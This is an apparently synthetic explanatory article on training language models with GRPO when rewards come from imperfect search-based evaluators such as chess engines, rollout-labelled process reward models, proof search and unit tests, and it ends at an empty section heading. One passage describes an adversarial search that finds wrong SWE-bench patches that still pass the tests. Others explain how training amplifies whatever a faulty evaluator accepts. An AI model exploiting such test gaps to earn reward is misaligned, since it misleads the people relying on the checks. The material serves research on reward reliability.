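# Training language models on noisy rewards from search-based evaluators

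## How an evaluator's score changes a language model

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning usually comes late in a language model's training. The model writes responses to a prompt, a program called the evaluator gives each response a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. The model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over the responses it might write, is called the policy. In school mathematics, the evaluator can compare a final answer with an answer key. Many tasks have no answer key, so the evaluator may have to search. For example, a chess engine plays out possible continuations, and other programs look for a proof or a counterexample. Because a search has to stop at some point, the scores it returns are estimates.

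### One group of chess moves

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes training language models to choose chess moves. In one position from the paper, White has 44 legal moves. One, queen to g7, is checkmate. Several other queen moves give check but lose the queen. Suppose the model answers the same prompt four times, proposing the mating move once and a losing check three times. A chess engine, which scores moves by looking ahead, finds the mate immediately. The simpler of the two reward schemes tried in the paper gives 1 for the best move and 0 for any other, so the four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0.

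A reward on its own does not tell the training procedure which way to push. As Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, points out, a score of 0.7 could be a triumph on a brutal question or a fumble on an easy one. Older methods train a second network to predict how well the model ought to do on each prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second network and compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the advantage:

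A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and G is the number of responses in the group. For rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The mating move therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each losing check gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, which gives 1.5 and −0.5 and leaves the argument as it is.)

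The training procedure then assigns the advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. It raises each token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If the model wrote three paragraphs of reasoning before naming its move, the update makes that reasoning more or less likely along with the move. The updated model then writes the next batch of responses, and the cycle repeats. Hwang and colleagues used 8 responses per prompt and ran 150 such steps; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question.

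### Where the engine's number comes from

An engine such as Stockfish, a free program used in much of the chess research, scores a move by searching a game tree. The root of the tree is the current position, and each branch is a legal move that leads to a new position, with its own branches for the opponent's replies. The engine follows the branches some way ahead, then uses a formula or a small neural network to estimate who stands better in each position where it stops. It passes these estimates back towards the root, assuming that both sides play their best. A position takes the value of the best branch for the engine's side when that side is to move, and the value of the worst when the opponent is to move.

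Suppose White can either capture a pawn or make a quiet move, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to the capture lead to positions worth +1 and −4 pawns to White, and the replies to the quiet move lead to positions worth +0.2 and +0.5. Black would choose the reply that is worse for White, which gives −4 after the capture and +0.2 after the quiet move, so the quiet move is better. An engine that stopped right after White's move would count the extra pawn and prefer the capture.

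Looking further ahead takes much more computation. With 44 moves available at every turn, a search faces almost 2,000 possible sequences after two moves and about 165 million after five. Engines skip most of these but still cannot follow an ordinary game to its end, so whoever sets up the training has to fix a search budget, which limits the depth, time or number of continuations sampled. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, ran Stockfish to depth 12 to score moves during training. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), which also uses chess, used depth 25 for training positions and depth 30 for test positions, to make the test scores more precise.

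Engines report their scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. How much a given loss matters depends on the position. Losing two pawns may decide a level game, but a player who is a queen and a rook ahead will win anyway. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary by language models, therefore converts centipawns into an estimated probability of winning before it labels a move good or bad. Hwang and colleagues used such a probability directly as their other reward. It came from a network trained on 15 billion moves scored by Stockfish, and a move with an estimated 67% chance of winning received a reward of 0.67. Kshirsagar instead calculated the reward from centipawns as exp(−loss/120), where the loss is the gap between the chosen move and the engine's best. The best move receives 1, a loss of half a pawn 0.66, a loss of two pawns 0.19 and a loss of five pawns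 0.02. An illegal move receives −1.

Graded rewards like these go through the same formula, so a move's advantage depends on the other moves in its group. If a group contains four of Kshirsagar's cases (the best move, a half-pawn slip, a two-pawn blunder and an illegal move), the advantages are about 1.04, 0.59, −0.03 and −1.60. Training barely pushes the model toward or away from the blunder, because the illegal move lowers the group's average reward to about the blunder's own. If another half-pawn slip replaces the illegal move, the same blunder has an advantage of −1.52.

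The division by the standard deviation matters even more when the scores are noisy. Take four moves that are about equally good, with estimated winning chances of 0.52, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.50. Their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a difference of one percentage point produces as large an update as the difference between a winning move and a losing one. If the engine's estimates can be off by a few percentage points, that update may be only noise. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) raises a related objection, that the division gives different questions different weights in training. Some later methods omit the division, which would make the four advantages above 0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01.

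### When the score is wrong

The measured reward is the number the evaluator returns, and the true reward is the quality the designer wants, which the designer has to define. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty evaluators, note that if the aim is valid reasoning, an evaluator makes an error when it rewards a correct answer reached through flawed steps. The chess paper *Hallucinations on the Board* leaves out 60 of its 325 positions because the engine rated the move in them as a middling inaccuracy, and human annotators routinely disagree with the engine about such moves, often for sound practical reasons. Whether the engine is wrong about them depends on whether the designer wants moves for an engine to play or advice for people.

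A pass-or-fail evaluator can err by rewarding a wrong response (a false positive) or by failing to reward a correct one (a false negative).

Suppose now that the designer passes any move the engine rates as winning. One of the model's four moves does win, and another is a sacrifice that looks winning but fails because of a reply just beyond the engine's search depth. The true rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the measured rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. The measured rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training pushes the failed sacrifice up as hard as the winning move. It also pushes the winning move up less than it would with the true rewards, which give that move an advantage of 1.73, and pushes the other two bad moves down harder.

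Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the size of the whole update. If the evaluator passes k of the G responses, the update points from the average failed response towards the average passed one and is scaled by √(k(G − k)) / G. This factor is 0.43 for one pass in four and 0.50 for two. The group with the mistake therefore has the larger factor, even though one of the two passed responses its update points towards is a losing move.

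The factor is zero when all the responses pass or all fail, so the model learns nothing from such groups. The effect of a single error therefore depends heavily on the other responses in the group, as the following cases with four responses show.

| What happened | True rewards | Measured rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| False positive beside a right response | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
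| False negative on the only right response | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| False positive where every response is wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| False negative where every response is right | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |

A false negative on the only right response leaves the group with no update. A false positive in a group of wrong responses is worse, because it creates an update where there should be none, and the wrong response gets the full 1.73 with no right one to share it. Hard prompts often produce groups with only wrong responses. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two groups out of three. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous overall, using solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems where the checker compares answers and does no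 searching. In chess, a group can also be unanimous because the model proposes the same move eight times. In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deal with this by removing the moves already proposed from the list of allowed moves and sampling again.

### Limits on how far the model moves

The older of two common methods for restraining the update is clipping, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The training objective uses the ratio of a token's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that wrote the response. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. Hwang and colleagues set the band at 0.8 to 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10, the objective doesn't improve when that probability rises above 0.12 in a good response or falls below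 0.08 in a bad one.

Clipping has an effect only when the trainer makes several updates from the same batch of responses. *DeepSeekMath* uses one update per batch, which is also the default in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. With one update, the model being trained is still identical to the model that generated the responses when the trainer computes the ratio, so the ratio is 1 and clipping doesn't change it.

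The other device is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the penalty for each token as q − ln q − 1, where q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal. For a token whose probability has doubled, it is 0.19, which *DeepSeekMath* multiplies by a coefficient of 0.04 to get about 0.008. Hwang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001.

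Many current training runs have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, drops it, and Hugging Face's implementation of GRPO leaves it off by default, citing several studies that found it was not essential. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that without the penalty, the policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant output. *DAPO* used reference answers to compute rewards, and it seems unsafe to assume that dropping the penalty will work as well with a less reliable evaluator.

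Neither device distinguishes deserved rewards from undeserved ones. Both limit updates toward the failed sacrifice and the winning move alike, and small increases can still add up. If a token's probability rises by 20% in each of ten updates, it becomes about six times as likely. The model then proposes the move more often, which gives the evaluator more chances to pass it.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves, under idealised conditions, that GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards raises the model's probability of passing the check above that of the reference model. Gupta and Joshi observe that the result holds for any pass-or-fail reward, so GRPO amplifies everything the evaluator accepts, including false positives. How much harm this does must depend on whether the evaluator keeps making the same mistake. If an engine occasionally misjudges moves in no particular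 pattern, its errors will push the model in directions that partly cancel over thousands of groups, but if it always overrates the same kind of sacrifice, its errors will keep pushing the model the same way. Training on an approximately correct score might therefore make the model learn the task more slowly, learn less of it, or learn something else.

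## How search-based evaluators work and where their errors come from

A search-based evaluator scores a response by exploring what could follow from it, or what could prove or refute it, until its budget runs out. Examples include a chess engine and a program that has a language model finish a half-written solution several times and counts how often the answer is right. The term also covers networks trained to imitate such a search, although they do not search when scoring a response. It excludes checkers that only compare a final answer with an answer key.

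Some other evaluators look similar to search-based ones, but their scores need not settle on a definite value as the computing budget grows. A preference model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response people would choose. A language-model judge reads a response and returns a verdict. A fact-checker that queries a web search engine does search, but it looks for existing documents, and its mistakes come from documents that are missing, wrong or misread. By contrast, a chess engine with unlimited time would reach the true result of a position (a win, a draw or a loss with best play), and an unlimited search for a proof would find one if one existed. It is therefore useful to ask whether a larger budget would remove a given error in a search-based evaluator, though often it would not.

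### Chess engines with a limited search

An engine computes its score from estimates of the positions where its search stops, and these estimates can be wrong. Engine designers make the estimating network fast so that the engine can examine more positions, and they rely on the search to correct many of the network's mistakes. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) compared engines with and without search. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, solved 82.0% of 10,000 puzzles with its position estimates alone and 95.6% when it also looked ahead with 400 simulations. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design, solved 95.9% without search and 99.6% with it.

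An engine's strength also depends on how it divides its time. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds for each legal move in one setting and 1.5 seconds for the whole position in another. The total time is about equal, because a position has roughly 30 legal moves on average. Stockfish was 224 Elo points stronger with the undivided time, a lead that gives the stronger player an expected score of about 78%. This is probably because an engine looking only for the best move can abandon bad moves early. A graded reward, however, needs a reasonable score for any move the language model proposes, including a bad one.

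Other errors come from events just past the point where the search stops. Suppose a chess engine searches four half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and White's bishop, worth about three pawns, is trapped. After most White moves, the search includes Black taking the bishop, so the engine scores those moves at −3. But White can also give up two pawns, each with a threat that Black must answer by taking the pawn. The search then ends after four half-moves with White two pawns down and the bishop still on the board, so the engine scores this line at −2 and chooses it. Black then takes the bishop, leaving White the equivalent of five pawns down.

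Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. Engines reduce it by following captures and checks beyond the normal depth until the position is quiet. Searching deeper also helps, but a slow enough threat can still lie beyond the search depth unless the search reaches the end of the game. These errors occur in positions with particular features, such as a loss that a player can delay but not prevent, rather than at random, so an engine that makes one tends to repeat it in similar positions. The full reward for the failed sacrifice in the earlier example was an error of this type.

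Taking the highest of several estimates also biases the result upward, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose White has ten equally good moves, and the engine's estimate of each is off by a random amount with standard deviation s. The engine gives the position the highest of the ten estimates, which probably belongs to a move it has overrated. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is on average 1.54s above the true value. The average excess is 0.56s with two moves and 2.04s with thirty. If s is half a pawn, the engine would overrate White's position with ten equal moves by about three-quarters of a pawn on average.

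When Black is to move, the engine takes the lowest estimate instead, which biases the score downward. If White has ten equal moves and Black has ten equal replies to each, and the engine searches no further, its score for White is about 0.7s too low on average. Taking the lowest estimate among Black's replies lowers each branch's score by an average of 1.54s, and taking the highest score among White's moves offsets a little over half of that.

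The size of this bias depends on how many good alternatives a player has, so GRPO doesn't remove it by subtracting the group's average, as it would a bias that shifted every score equally. If the engine stops after Black's reply, a move that leaves Black two equal replies scores 0.56s below its true value, while a move that leaves thirty scores 2.04s below. Training would then favour forcing moves, which leave few good replies, over quiet moves of the same value.

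Rewards based on the gap between a move and the engine's best move can also penalize moves that are just as good as the best one. Suppose ten moves are equally good and the engine's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 30 centipawns. Under Kshirsagar's formula, exp(−loss/120), the move with the highest estimate receives 1. The other nine appear to lose 51 centipawns on average, and a loss of that size earns only 0.65. These calculations assume independent errors. An engine's errors in closely related positions probably tend to go in the same direction, so the real bias should be smaller.

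### Networks that imitate an engine

Searching every move that a language model proposes takes time, so some evaluators use a neural network that has learned to predict the engine's score. To train one, Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games on Lichess, a free chess site, and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing.

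They converted each score from centipawns into a chance of winning with a formula that Lichess uses:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

By this formula, losing two pawns lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 32% in a level position, but only from 99.4% to 98.8% for a player who is a queen and a rook (about 14 pawns) ahead. Ruoss and colleagues then divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict which bin a move belongs in. The largest version has 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It takes in a description of the board and a move, assigns a probability to each bin, and averages the bins' values, weighted by probability, to get the score. It does this without searching the moves that could follow. Hwang and colleagues used this network for their graded reward.

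The training labels for such a network contain whatever mistakes Stockfish makes in 50 milliseconds, and the network adds mistakes of its own. With enough data, random label errors should largely average out. But if Stockfish consistently misjudges a certain kind of position, nothing in the training data corrects the error, and the network will reproduce it.

The 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, against 99.8% for the Stockfish setting that supplied its labels, so it failed about 23 times as often. In a tournament between programs, it was 412 Elo points weaker. Puzzle accuracy improved with network size, but with diminishing returns. It rose from 88.9% with 9 million parameters to 94.5% with 136 million, and doubling the size again added less than one point. Ruoss and colleagues consider it unclear whether further growth would close the gap with Stockfish.

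Solving puzzles is also an easier test than providing a training reward, because GRPO depends on the order of mediocre moves as well as the identity of the best one. The top choice of the 9-million-parameter network matched Stockfish's in about 63% of test positions, but its ranking of all the legal moves had a correlation of only 0.26 with Stockfish's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Many legal moves differ so little in value that Stockfish's own ordering of them may be partly noise, which would account for some of the disagreement.

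Some faults come from the information the network receives. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, but the network's input is only the current board. It can therefore give a winning score to a move that lets the opponent claim a draw. Other faults come from the labels. Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced mate a value of 100%, whatever its length. In a game against a human, the 9-million-parameter version could have forced mate in three moves but chose a mate in five, because both moves fell in the top value bin. A language model rewarded by such a network has almost no incentive to choose the faster win, and in a very strong position it may have little incentive to make progress.

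More computing time does not fix these errors, because the network makes a single pass for each move and does no search that could be extended. Its designers would have to change the labels or inputs, or enlarge the network, and then retrain it.

### Rollouts that score a step by how the solution ends

In mathematics, the search can start from a partial solution. A language model called the completer continues the solution several times from a given step to a final answer. Each continuation is a Monte Carlo rollout, a random sample of how the solution might continue. The evaluator scores the step by how many of the final answers match an answer key. This gives every intermediate step a label, which the answer key alone doesn't provide.

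*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimated it with eight rollouts. The paper considered soft labels, which are the share of rollouts that reach the right answer, and hard labels, which are 1 if any rollout reaches it and 0 otherwise. It used hard labels on about 440,000 solutions to train a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. A process reward model that learns from rollouts, unlike one that learns from human labels, is therefore another case of a network imitating a search. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of quality introduces some noise, but found the labels useful for training.

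Running rollouts from every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu et al., 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which uses fewer rollouts by finding the first wrong step through repeated halving. In a wrong solution with 16 steps, it first runs rollouts from the end of step 8. If any of them succeeds, it treats the first eight steps as sound and looks for the error in the second half. If all fail, it looks in the first half. Four such tests find the step, so with eight rollouts per test, the search takes 32 rollouts instead of the 128 needed to test all 16 steps. Luo and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million step labels this way.

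The halving argument assumes that rollouts produce no false positives or false negatives. But if the completer has a 30% chance of finishing correctly from a sound step, all eight rollouts fail 5.8% of the time (0.7⁸), and the step scores zero. On a harder problem, where the chance is 10%, this happens 43% of the time. A single wrong test also makes the halving search settle on the wrong step. If the only error in a 16-step solution is in the last step, all four tests begin from sound reasoning, and with a 30% chance of success per rollout, at least one test wrongly fails 21% of the time.

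Using 32 rollouts instead of eight would nearly eliminate these false negatives, because a sound step with a 30% success rate would almost never score zero. But more rollouts also produce more false positives with hard labels, which mark a step as sound if even one rollout succeeds. Suppose the completer gets from an unsound step to the right answer 5% of the time, by luck or by noticing the mistake. The chance that the step is labeled sound is then 34% with eight rollouts and 81% with 32.

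On the same numbers, one success is weak evidence that a step is sound. If sound and unsound steps are equally common and have success rates of 30% and 5%, a step with exactly one success in eight is more likely to be unsound (59%) than sound. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies process reward models that handle images as well as text, similarly finds that steps labelled correct on very few successes behave in training like steps with the wrong label, because those successes are often incidental.

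In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran eight rollouts per step and varied how many had to succeed for the step to be labelled correct. Their process reward models got worse as this threshold rose. A higher threshold removes some lucky successes, but it probably also labels many sound steps in hard problems as wrong. It may be better to leave doubtful steps out of the training data than to label them wrong.

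Even with unlimited rollouts, the soft label would converge to the probability that this completer reaches the right answer from this step. That probability depends on the completer's skill as well as the step, because a weak completer can fail after sound reasoning and a strong one can repair a mistake.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi et al., 2025) found both effects when it compared rollout labels from four models with human annotations of 3,400 solutions. The rollouts placed the first error too early mostly on questions that the completer seldom solved by itself. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the stronger of the models the paper describes, errors placed too late were concentrated in questions that the model usually solved. A better completer therefore places the first error too early less often, but can place it too late more often.

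This may explain why a stronger completer doesn't reliably give better labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven models with the labels people gave each step in PRM800K, a large set of solutions. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63.1%, less than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. Changing the number of rollouts didn't remove the disagreement either.

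Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the human labels, since Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. But Xie and colleagues also used a second language model to look for rollouts in which the completer had explicitly corrected the step being tested, and counted these as failures. Agreement rose for all seven completers, to between 66.7% and 71.0%, so self-correction explains part of the error, but much of it remains.

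To measure how rollout labels affect a process reward model, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on 860,000 solutions with rollout labels, one on the same solutions with labels from a language-model judge, and one on 264,000 solutions with human labels. They then used the benchmark ProcessBench to test how well each model located the first error in a solution. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones and is high only if both are high.

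| Source of the step labels | F1, average of four problem sets | F1, school mathematics (GSM8K) | F1, olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) | Correct answers when choosing the best of eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels gave the best results on easy problems and by far the worst on hard ones. On the olympiad problems, the model trained on them located the error in 12.1% of flawed solutions and recognised only 54.4% of sound solutions as sound. This fits the explanation that the labels reflect the completer's skill, since a completer that usually solves a problem can usually reach the right answer from a sound step.

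The order reverses in the last column, which shows how often each model picked a correct answer from eight solutions to a problem. The differences are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers did slightly better than all three models, at 66.2%. Still, a designer who tested only final answers would have chosen the rollout labels without seeing how poorly they identify errors. The rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was in about 40% of the examples, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those.

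### Searches that can settle a question only one way

A search can show that a claim is true by finding a proof, or false by finding a counterexample. If it finds neither, the claim remains undecided, but the training procedure must still assign a reward. A chess engine can likewise prove that a forced mate exists by finding one, but failing to find one within its search depth does not prove that none exists.

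Suppose an evaluator tries to prove a model's claim in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and returns 0 if it runs out of time. Every true claim whose proof takes too long to find is a false negative. A longer time limit reduces these errors, but nobody can say in advance how long it has to be. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives no figure for how often proof searches fail on true claims, and the rate would be hard to measure without already knowing which claims are true.

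A proof that Lean accepts is very reliable evidence for the formal statement, but that statement may differ from the problem the designer had in mind. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by a mechanical proof. Some statements were vacuous, so proving them showed nothing about the intended problem, and others were impossible to prove. They also cite a system that translates a model's answers into Lean before trying to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15 in every 100 answers it accepted were wrong. A one-sided search can therefore make errors in both directions when the translation is unreliable, and searching longer doesn't improve the translation.

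Unit tests, the most common way to reward a model for writing code, search for counterexamples. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. A typical test suite covers very few of the possible inputs, because the evaluator tries only those chosen in advance. A program that gives the wrong output on 1% of inputs would pass ten randomly chosen tests 90% of the time, but would pass 800 such tests only about 0.03% of the time. A program that fails on 0.1% of inputs would still pass all 800 almost half the time. If none of the tests covers a special case, such as an empty list, running more tests of the same kind will not expose a fault there.

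Gupta and Joshi collect audits which suggest that having too few tests matters in practice. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, by a factor of 80, the measured success rates of language models fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%. For MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs from an untrained base model that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so a stricter set of tests is not necessarily more accurate.

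SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair real software. An attacker that kept revising its attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests in 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and a single attempt was enough in 18.4% of them. Because the attacker was deliberately looking for wrong patches, 28.5% is roughly the share of tasks whose tests have a gap that a determined search can find, not the rate at which ordinary mistakes pass. That share may matter more when training rewards any patch that passes.

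Writing more tests can reduce false positives, but defective tests cause false negatives, in which the evaluator reports a false counterexample to a correct patch. In the same audit, 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to close the gaps were defective and rejected even the reference patch.

A larger budget has very different effects on these errors:

| Evaluator | Source of error | Effect on the score | Does a larger search budget remove the error? |
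|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine with a limited search | Inaccurate estimates of the positions where the search stops | Too high or too low | Largely, since the search corrects many of them |
| | Events beyond the horizon | Often too high for moves that only delay a loss | In part; the horizon moves further away |
| | Choosing the best of several noisy estimates | Depends on the number of alternatives and on whose turn comes last | It shrinks as the estimates improve |
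| Network that imitates an engine | Mistakes in the engine's labels, imperfect imitation, missing information | Too high or too low | No; the network has no search budget and needs new training |
| Rollouts from a reasoning step | Too few samples | Some sound steps score zero | Yes |
| | The completer's failures and self-corrections | Too low for some sound steps, too high for some unsound ones | No; with hard labels, more rollouts pass more unsound steps |
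| Search for a proof | No proof found in time | False negatives | In part; some proofs may stay out of reach |
| | A formal statement that doesn't match the problem | False positives and false negatives | No |
| Search for a counterexample, including unit tests | No failing input among those tried | False positives | Only if the added inputs reach the fault |
| | A faulty test | Mostly false negatives | No |

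## Random error in the reward

An evaluator's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right. Few of the errors described so far fit this definition exactly. Error from sampling only a few rollouts comes close, but a chess engine's mistakes depend on the position, and a proof search runs out of time more often on hard claims. Random error is still the easiest kind to study, because researchers can produce it by flipping some of a reliable checker's verdicts and can work out its effects with fairly simple mathematics. The training experiments below all use answer keys, unit tests or learned reward models rather than chess engines or proof searches.

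### Youden's index and the speed of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that random error changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. They start with one prompt and divide the model's possible responses into good and bad, with p as the share of bad ones. The evaluator passes some of the bad responses (its false-positive rate, FPR) and rejects some of the good ones (its false-negative rate, FNR). Youden's index combines the two rates:

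J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is the chance that a good response passes minus the chance that a bad one does. A perfect evaluator has a J of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a J of 0. If bad responses pass more often than good ones, J is negative.

A good response earns 1 − FNR on average and a bad one earns FPR, so their average rewards differ by J. GRPO subtracts the same group average from both, which leaves the difference alone, and then divides by the standard deviation σ. In a large group, the average advantage of good responses therefore exceeds that of bad ones by

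J / σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q = (1 − FNR) − J × p

Here q is the share of all responses that pass. Suppose half the responses are bad, and the evaluator passes 10% of the bad ones and rejects 20% of the good ones. Then J is 0.7, q is 0.45 and σ is just under 0.50, which gives a gap of about 1.41. With a perfect evaluator, the gap would be 1 / 0.5 = 2.0. Training still moves the model in the right direction, but the gap is about 70% as large.

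To get from the gap to a speed of learning, Rad and colleagues treat training as a continuous process with learning rate η. The share of bad responses then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

The last factor makes learning slow when nearly all the responses are good or nearly all are bad, because there is then little difference within the group to compare. J is the only term in the equation that can change sign, so it determines whether the share of bad responses rises or falls. The share falls towards zero if J is positive, stays the same apart from chance fluctuations if J is zero, and rises until every response is bad if J is negative. Two evaluators with J values of 0.3 and 0.9 would therefore both drive the bad share towards zero, but at different speeds, which is what the paper's title refers to.

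The full model groups responses into several recurring approaches to the problem, some right and some wrong, and the sign of J still determines whether the right ones displace the wrong ones. Among the right approaches, the one that starts out most probable displaces the others, even with a perfect evaluator. The common end point is therefore only a share of right answers and doesn't indicate how varied those answers are.

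Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. By their own equation, the delay can be much longer for a model that already does well. With a perfect evaluator, σ shrinks as the responses become uniformly good, and dividing by it magnifies the few differences that remain. False negatives keep σ large, because the evaluator goes on rejecting some good responses at random. Solving the equation for the example above, with half the responses bad at the start, gives these training times in units of 1/η:

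| Bad responses fall from 50% to | Perfect evaluator | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 20 | 65 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 584 | 9.2 |

The ratio keeps growing because the bad share eventually falls as 1/t² without false negatives, but only as 1/t with them. False negatives can therefore slow training a great deal when the designer wants a very reliable model.

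### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the argument by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct and flipped some at random, independently for each response. They trained with GRPO, using eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. After 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems, they measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaging five runs for each setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

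| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results closely followed the sign of J. The model improved at every positive value, barely changed at zero, and lost nearly all its ability at −0.1, even though an evaluator at that value is only slightly worse than a coin toss. The length limit may have caused some of the loss, since a deteriorating model may write longer responses, and the training software cuts off responses that exceed the limit and gives them a reward of zero.

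The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 percentage points, so false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their long-run rates, but those rates favour an evaluator without false negatives, which is the opposite of this result. The formula for the gap explains the result better. When 87% of the responses are bad, as at the start of this experiment, an evaluator with 70% false positives passes about three-quarters of the group, so a good response gains little by passing. An evaluator with 70% false negatives and no false positives passes only about 4%, all of them good, so a response that passes gains much more. J/σ is 0.68 in the first case and 1.56 in the second.

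That comparison assumes large groups. With only eight responses, the evaluator that seldom passes anything would fail the entire group about 73% of the time, leaving nothing to learn from. Accounting for this reduces the two gaps to about 0.60 and 0.75, which still favours false negatives. By the same calculation, the order should reverse on problems that the model usually solves. If the errors are random, then, a strict evaluator would be better for hard problems and a lenient one with equal J would be better for easy problems.

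### When training has to stop

The claim about a common end point assumes unlimited training. The programming experiment cannot test it because accuracy was still rising when the runs ended, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where it would have ended up. When training stopped, the noisy evaluators had produced worse models.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether extra computing can make up for noisy rewards. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from an automatic check.) Its experiments train two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. They add controlled false positives and false negatives to the rewards, and increase computing by sampling more responses per prompt. The gap in accuracy between clean and noisy training persisted even after a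 substantial increase. This is evidence against relying on more samples to compensate for a noisy evaluator in practice. It doesn't refute a claim about unlimited training, because sampling more responses per prompt improves the estimate of each update but doesn't give the model more updates.

### When a penalty holds the model back

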